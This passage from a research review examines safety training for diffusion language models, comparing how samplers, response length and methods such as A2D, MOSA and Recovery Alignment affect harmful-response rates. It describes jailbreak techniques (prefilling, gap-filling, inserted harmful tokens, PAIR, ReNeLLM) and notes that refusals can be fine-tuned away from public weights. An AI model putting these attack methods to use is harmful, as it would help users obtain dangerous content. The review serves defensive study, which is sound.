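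Wang and colleagues' remedy is a sampler that keeps a refusal word once it has stayed strong for three steps in a row. On HarmBench, it lowered the harmful-response rate from 10.0 to 5.3 per cent for Dream and from 28.8 to 23.3 per cent for LLaDA. Both starting rates are higher than other teams measured on the same benchmark, so only the differences are informative. Scores on GSM8K barely changed. The rule can only add refusals, and Wang and colleagues did not test harmless prompts that look harmful, so part of the gain may come from the models becoming more likely to refuse anything suspicious.

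### Changing the sampler and keeping the weights

*TrustLDM* (Mo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of sampler settings on fixed weights. It tested Dream and three LLaDA models on 50 harmful questions from AdvBench and the 100 from JailbreakBench, with each model filling in its answers in six orders: left to right, right to left, at random, and by three measures of confidence. On plain requests, the harmful-response rate averaged over the four models was between 0 and 2 per cent in every order. Dream's rate rounded to zero on both sets.

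Safety training held up when the sampler wrote from right to left, at least with direct requests and blocks of 64 tokens. This is the most surprising result, because safety training works mainly through the opening words, which this sampler leaves until last. The most likely explanation for the result is that the models recognise the request from the prompt and predict the end of a refusal as readily as its beginning.

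Response length made more difference. With the same weights, the harmful-response rate on direct requests rose from about 1 per cent at 128 or 256 tokens to about 14 per cent at 1,024. Mo and colleagues suggest that longer answers give a model more opportunity to drift into unsafe text. Most published tests of Dream and LLaDA stop at 128 tokens, so they would not detect this increase.

The table sets these effects beside that of changing the weights.

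| What changed | What stayed the same | Requests | Harmful-response rate (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream's weights, through instruction tuning | sampler | direct | 66.5 to 1.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| LLaDA's weights, through instruction tuning | sampler | direct | 86.3 to 1.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Order of filling in | weights of four models | direct | 0 to 2 in all six orders | Mo and colleagues |
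| Length, from 256 to 1,024 tokens | weights | direct | about 1 to about 14 | Mo and colleagues |
| Early keeping of refusal words | Dream's weights | direct, HarmBench | 10.0 to 5.3 | Wang and colleagues |
| Confidence-based to random selection | LLaDA's weights | jailbreaks | about 10 points lower | Li and colleagues |

Changing the weights moves the harmful-response rate by 65 to 85 points, while changing the sampler moves it by at most 14. The weights therefore determine whether a model refuses direct requests. But a 14-point rise after conversion would be a serious failure, so a tester can't ignore the sampler. The sampler also affects autoregressive models. Those tested by Howard and colleagues lost between 2 and 16 per cent of their greedy refusals under high-temperature sampling, depending on the model.

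These experiments probably understate what parallel drawing can do. Mo and colleagues used 256 steps for 256 tokens, so the sampler kept an average of one token per step and mixtures had little chance to form. He and colleagues used 32 steps for 128 tokens, or four tokens per step. Both teams tested LLaDA on the same 100 JailbreakBench requests with GPT-4o as the judge. Mo and colleagues found about 1 per cent of the answers harmful, while He and colleagues found 15 per cent. Dream scored zero in both tests. The two-token example predicts this pattern if Dream refuses these requests more firmly than LLaDA does. The comparison is only suggestive, because the response lengths differed and the teams may have given the judge different instructions.

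Converted models are built for speed, so in normal use they keep many tokens per step. DiffusionGemma's ability to revise tokens within a block should repair many mixtures of incompatible tokens, but its refusals could still depend on the number of steps. A simple test is to run the same harmful prompts on the same weights at several step limits. If refusals become more common as the steps increase, the sampler was suppressing them. If they stay low at every setting, the weights are more likely at fault.

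## Redoing safety training after conversion

A developer who has converted a model can rely on its existing refusals, repeat ordinary safety training, or train it to refuse in ways that suit diffusion. Relying on existing refusals requires no further training, and it seems to have worked for Fast-dLLM v2 on direct requests. He and colleagues also argue that diffusion protects a model against jailbreaks written for autoregressive models, though they say the protection is not absolute. Other researchers think inherited refusals are not enough, because a diffusion model accepts partly filled responses, which left-to-right safety training never covered.

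Whichever option the developer picks, one safety test after conversion is not enough. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of safety, jailbreak and ordinary prompts after every fine-tuning update. It also says the field cannot reliably certify that a model stays aligned after quantization, distillation or local fine-tuning. Conversion usually changes a model far more than quantization does.

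### Ordinary post-training

LLaDA2.0 is the best-documented case of full post-training after conversion. Bie and colleagues used SFT and then DPO, and had to adapt both to diffusion.

Masked SFT trains only on the hidden tokens, so when the first words of a refusal are visible, the model learns nothing from that example about how to begin one. Bie and colleagues therefore use each response twice, with opposite masks, so that every token is hidden exactly once. They also leave out masking rates near 0 and 1, because the model learns little from them. That choice could weaken refusals, since the model starts every answer to a user with all the tokens hidden. Bie and colleagues do not give their limits, but if training used only rates between 5 and 95 per cent, the chance that a block of 32 tokens is entirely hidden would fall from about 3 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

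DPO needs the probability of a whole answer, which a masked diffusion model can't compute exactly because it could have filled in the same text in a vast number of orders. Bie and colleagues replace it with an estimate B, a weighted sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to masked tokens. The loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta B(x_w) - \Delta B(x_l)\big]\Big),\qquad \Delta B(x) = B_\theta(x) - B_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

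Here $x_w$ is the better answer, $x_l$ is the worse one, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and "ref" is the frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may move from that copy. Bie and colleagues report no safety result, so we can't tell from LLaDA2.0 whether ordinary post-training is enough.

Jeung and colleagues come closer to an answer because they tested three kinds of ordinary safety training on Dream-Instruct as baselines for their own method, A2D. All three used BeaverTails or a related dataset, which are public collections of prompts with answers labelled safe or harmful. The first baseline taught the model to refuse harmful prompts, the second trained it only on the safe answers, and the third used preference training with a variant of DPO. The table includes a gap-filling attack, which gives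 the model a harmful answer with passages blanked out and has it fill them in.

| Extra training for Dream-Instruct | Direct requests | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Prefilling | Gap-filling | Mathematics score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 11.0 | 41.5 | 64.0 | 84.4 | 57.2 | 57.4 |
| Refusals to harmful prompts | 0.0 | 31.9 | 30.2 | 34.4 | 85.4 | 46.9 | 54.3 |
| Safe answers only | 31.5 | 75.4 | 36.7 | 63.1 | 89.4 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
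| Preference pairs | 0.0 | 4.0 | 28.5 | 12.7 | 68.1 | 56.2 | 56.4 |
| A2D | 0.0 | 3.8 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 57.4 |

*Harmful-response rates in per cent on the first 160 HarmBench prompts, then average scores on two mathematics and science tests and two coding tests, from the measurements of Jeung and colleagues.*

Training on safe answers alone raised Dream's harmful-response rate on direct requests from 0.2 to 31.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore remove refusals from a converted diffusion model, as it can from autoregressive models. The BeaverTails data are less neutral than mathematics problems, though, because many of the prompts sound harmful. The safe answers include helpful replies to risky-sounding questions, and training on these pushes a model towards compliance.

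Refusal training nearly halved the success of prefilling, but PAIR succeeded almost three times as often as before, and the mathematics score fell by 10 points. It also made Dream's over-refusal worse. Dream answered ten of the 70 long OR-Bench prompts before the training and three after it.

Preference training was clearly the best of the ordinary methods. It improved results against every attack and lowered ability by only about a point, although each training step took three times as much computing. Gap-filling still worked on 68 per cent of prompts. A developer who lets users write only the prompt could reasonably stop at preference training.

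### A2D: stopping wherever harm appears

A2D (Any-Order, Any-Step Defense) trains the model to put an end-of-text token in any gap inside a harmful answer. The training program takes a harmful prompt with a harmful answer, draws a masking rate at random and blanks out that share of the answer. An ordinary diffusion objective would ask for the missing words. A2D asks for the end-of-text token at every blank. With z for the prompt and the partly blanked answer, and e for the end-of-text token, the loss is

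$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(y_j^{*}\mid z),\qquad y_j^{*}=\begin{cases} e & \text{if the answer is harmful}\\ y_j & \text{if it is safe}\end{cases}$$

Safe answers, including those to harmful prompts, keep their original words $y_j$ as targets so that the model does not learn to stop on every answer. Because the masking rate varies from almost 0% to almost 100%, the model learns to stop at any stage of denoising and at any position.

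Jeung and colleagues report 30,000 training examples in their main text, but their itemised counts add up to 3,021, of which 1,733 are harmful. They more likely trained on the smaller number. Ten passes over 3,021 examples in batches of 16 is about 1,900 LoRA updates, each requiring no more compute than an SFT step.

After A2D, the average harmful-response rate over the five tests in the table fell from 40.2 to 2.8 per cent for Dream, from 60.2 to 6.8 per cent for LLaDA, and from 58.4 to 9.1 per cent for LLaDA-1.5. The defence also held when Jeung and colleagues changed the order in which the sampler fills the canvas. With Dream, gap-filling succeeded on more than 80 per cent of prompts in each of five orders before A2D, and on none afterwards.

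In that test, PAIR and ReNeLLM almost never worked when Dream wrote from right to left, even before A2D, because the model mostly produced end-of-text tokens. Jeung and colleagues attribute this to the left-to-right habits of Qwen2.5, Dream's source. It may also explain part of Dream's perfect right-to-left score in Mo and colleagues' test, in which case safety training would have contributed little to that score.

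Safety training reduced ordinary abilities only slightly. Dream lost 0.8 points on general knowledge and reasoning, 1.3 on mathematics and nothing on code. A2D models refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts. On the 70 harder OR-Bench prompts, the number answered fell from 39 to 33 for LLaDA and from 10 to 9 for Dream, but rose from 32 to 38 for LLaDA-1.5. However, a model that refuses by ending its text often gives users an empty or truncated reply without an explanation.

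The end-of-text token works better than other stop signals. Jeung and colleagues tried three alternatives (an unused token, "the" and "claim"), which blocked attacks almost as well but lowered MMLU from 63.2 to between 55.3 and 60.5. Diffusion models already pad short answers with end-of-text tokens, so training them to stop with this token probably disturbs less of what they know. Developers can also use the token's probability to stop generation early. Stopping whenever it was above 0.9 at the first blank in the first step made refusals six times faster, and the model refused 1.6 per cent of harmless XSTest prompts under this rule.

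### MOSA: refusing in the middle

Xie and colleagues based MOSA (Middle-tOken Safety Alignment) on the idea that the middle of a diffusion model's response matters more for safety than its opening. When they wrote a compliant phrase into LLaDA's blank response, the attack worked better the later the phrase appeared. Wang and colleagues, however, found refusal signals concentrated in the leading positions, which suggests that the opening matters most. The findings may differ because Xie and colleagues changed the phrase along with its position, using a phrase of agreement at the start and a procedural one, such as "The next step is", further on. A procedural phrase implies that instructions have already begun, so it may make the attack more effective wherever it appears.

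There is better evidence that attackers can't easily control the middle of a response. A search for prompt additions that would make LLaDA write a chosen phrase succeeded on 33 per cent of questions for the first token and on 2 per cent for the thirtieth. LLaDA fills its canvas mostly from left to right, so a prompt has much less control over later tokens, but a developer can train any position directly.

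MOSA trains on 3,000 harmful questions from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should decline. For each question, the training program picks one refusal sentence that ends with an end-of-text token and one harmful continuation. It slides each sentence along positions 20 to 60 of the response and records the highest log-probability the model gives it there. The reward is the refusal's score minus the harmful continuation's score. A penalty with a weight of 0.05 discourages drift from a frozen copy of the model. Training took about 12 minutes on two Nvidia A100 chips.

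Xie and colleagues tested LLaDA with eight jailbreaks on HarmBench. The average harmful-response rate was 74 per cent for the original model and 8 per cent after MOSA. Scores fell from 69.8 to 68.3 on GSM8K, from 66.4 to 65.9 on MMLU and from 32.8 to 30.4 on HumanEval. The paper does not report how often the model refuses harmless requests, which matters because all of MOSA's training questions were harmful. Xie and colleagues say that MOSA is weaker against requests embedded in stories.

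Xie and colleagues trained a second copy of LLaDA in the same way but aimed the reward at the opening tokens instead of the middle of the response, and its average rate was 30 per cent. So about two thirds of the improvement came from training that an autoregressive model could also receive, and one third from moving the target to the middle. They attribute the larger share to the SORRY-Bench questions, which include prompts disguised with 20 common jailbreaking techniques.

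Some of the rest may be an artefact of scoring. Xie and colleagues observed that a model under attack sometimes starts to comply, reaches the refusal in the middle of its answer and then becomes incoherent. Judges count such an answer as safe, and for a harmful request it mostly is, but the model did not decline in any useful sense.

### Recovery training

Yamabe and Sakuma, in *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, attribute the weakness to the usual safety training methods, which teach a model to refuse starting from a fully masked response. The model therefore never learns what to do when part of a harmful answer is already there. They tested this by inserting tokens from a harmful answer into LLaDA's response early in a 128-step run. One token raised the harmful-response rate on JailbreakBench from 2 to 17 per cent, and about sixteen tokens raised it to 89 per cent.

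Their remedy, Recovery Alignment, starts training from such contaminated canvases:

1. Take a prompt and an answer from BeaverTails and place some of the answer's tokens in the canvas.
2. Let the model denoise the rest.
3. Have a reward model, a separate network trained to grade answers, score the result for safety and usefulness.
4. Update the model towards the responses that scored higher than others for the same prompt.

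With q for the prompt, r for the harmful answer, $r_t$ for the canvas contaminated at step t and $r_T$ for the finished response, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,r)}\big[R(q, r_T)\big],\qquad r_t \sim m_t(\cdot\mid r),\quad r_T \sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q, r_t)$$

where R is the reward and $m_t$ the rule that decides which tokens of r stay visible. The amount of contamination grows steadily over the 2,500 training steps. A fixed amount worked worse, and too much made the model collect rewards with meaningless text. Yamabe and Sakuma also kept the harmless pairs in BeaverTails, because training on harmful ones alone caused over-refusal. Training took about 16 hours on four Nvidia H100 chips.

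The comparison below includes a control that received the same reinforcement learning from a blank canvas.

| Training for LLaDA-Instruct | Direct requests | About 4 harmful tokens inserted | About 16 inserted | Gap-filling | PAIR | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 44.0 | 88.7 | 92.0 | 44.3 | 92.7 |
| SFT on safe answers | 8.3 | 42.7 | 87.7 | 91.7 | 36.7 | 94.3 |
| DPO | 4.3 | 26.0 | 81.7 | 88.0 | 31.3 | 88.3 |
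| MOSA | 0.0 | 24.0 | 79.7 | 86.7 | 27.3 | 77.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from a blank canvas | 1.7 | 22.0 | 76.7 | 82.3 | 26.3 | 75.7 |
| Recovery Alignment | 0.0 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 35.7 | 10.0 | 72.3 |

*Harmful-response rate in per cent on JailbreakBench, judged by GPT-4o, from the measurements of Yamabe and Sakuma.*

Ordinary reinforcement learning, the control, barely helped once the canvas contained sixteen harmful tokens, while recovery training, which adds contaminated canvases, cut the rate from 88.7 to 8.3 per cent. Recovery training also helped against PAIR, which only rewords the prompt. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that a model trained this way can detect harmful text as it emerges and return to a safe response, whatever caused the harmful text. ReNeLLM still worked on 72 per cent of prompts, probably because its disguises keep the response from looking harmful on the surface.

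Average accuracy over eleven ability benchmarks was 52.2 before and 52.6 after. HumanEval fell from 22.0 to 17.1, while TruthfulQA rose from 47.6 to 53.4. None of the eleven benchmarks measures over-refusal.

MOSA looks much weaker in this table than in Xie and colleagues' own tests. Yamabe and Sakuma trained it on a different dataset that lacks SORRY-Bench's disguised prompts, and they used different attacks and a different judge. If the dataset is the main reason, the choice of training prompts matters about as much as the choice of position.

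### Applying the methods to other converted models

A2D is the only one of these methods with results on a converted model, Dream, whose refusals came from its own instruction data. Xie and colleagues trained only LLaDA, though they found the same left-to-right tendency in Dream's generation order. Yamabe and Sakuma used LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and MMaDA. No published test applies any of the three methods to Fast-dLLM v2 or DiffusionGemma, whose source models had already learned to refuse.

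The methods would also need some changes. With Fast-dLLM v2's 32-token blocks, MOSA's window would begin in the first block and end in the second, and a refusal in the second block would come too late to change the first. A2D should transfer more easily because it works token by token. But DiffusionGemma has no blank token, so a developer would have to choose which noisy positions get the end-of-text target. Recovery training might suit DiffusionGemma better than LLaDA, because DiffusionGemma can overwrite a harmful token in the current block, whereas LLaDA has to keep the token and write the rest of the text around it.

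With a 512-token canvas, LLaDA's harmful-response rate rose even with nothing inserted. Yamabe and Sakuma suspect that a long blank canvas steers the model toward long answers, which makes refusals less likely because they are short. A developer who trains on 128-token canvases, as they did, and then deploys with longer ones may lose some of the benefit of the safety training.

The value of safety training on partly filled responses depends on who can write into the canvas. Prefilling and gap-filling are not possible on a hosted chatbot that accepts only prompts, but they are on a service that lets users edit or complete a draft, and completing drafts is one of the main attractions of diffusion models. If the weights are public, someone who wants harmful answers can fine-tune the refusals away instead, so this training offers much less protection.

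A developer can also change the sampler instead of the weights, though this protects only those who use that sampler. In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) compute a safety signal for each position during denoising and revise the tokens with the strongest unsafe signal. They tested this on both masked and uniform-noise models and report a better balance of safety, text quality and computation than existing methods. The method is one of the few defences already tested on uniform noise, the kind DiffusionGemma uses.

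### What the gains imply

Large gains from so little training could mean that the models' refusals were weak and the training rebuilt them, or that the refusals were sound but covered too few situations and the training extended them. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to trust inheritance, because inheritance failed in the first case but provided most of the safety behavior in the second.

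The evidence on Dream suggests that A2D extended safety behaviour the model already had. Before any extra training, Dream gave harmful answers to only 0.2 per cent of direct harmful requests, so it could already recognise and refuse them. Nearly all of A2D's gains came on disguised requests and partly written answers.

A2D's results on autoregressive models also suggest that conversion did not cause Dream's vulnerability. Jeung and colleagues adapted the method to Qwen2.5-7B by training it to end the text after a harmful prefix. Averaged over direct requests, PAIR, ReNeLLM and prefilling, Qwen2.5's attack success rate fell from 27.4 to 4.1 per cent. Dream's fell from 29.2 to 3.3 per cent on the same four tests. This Qwen model was still autoregressive, so its gain can't come from repairing damage done by conversion. Most of Dream's gain on these tests probably also comes from correcting the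 shallow alignment that both kinds of model share.

Before training, MMaDA gave harmful answers to 80 per cent of direct requests. Reinforcement learning that started from a fully masked response cut this to 2 per cent. The result is harder to interpret because MMaDA builds on LLaDA. The training may have restored refusal behaviour learned earlier or taught it for the first time, and the final rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

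Measuring how quickly a converted model learns to refuse would distinguish the two explanations. A developer could run the paired conversion of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suggested earlier, leaving out the few safety examples in Fast-dLLM v2's data, then give both models A2D training on 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples. If the model converted from the Instruct version needs far fewer examples to reach a low harmful-response rate, it inherited something that the training extended. If both need about the same number, the training built the refusals and inheritance contributed little. Running the unconverted Instruct model through the same schedule would show how much conversion had slowed its learning.

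Training only on fraud examples could make the test sharper. A model that already recognises other kinds of harm should start refusing those too, while a model that learns refusal from scratch should mostly refuse fraud. Dream-Base and Dream-Instruct are both public, so they would make an easier first trial of the method, though it would measure the value of refusals taught after conversion rather than inherited ones.
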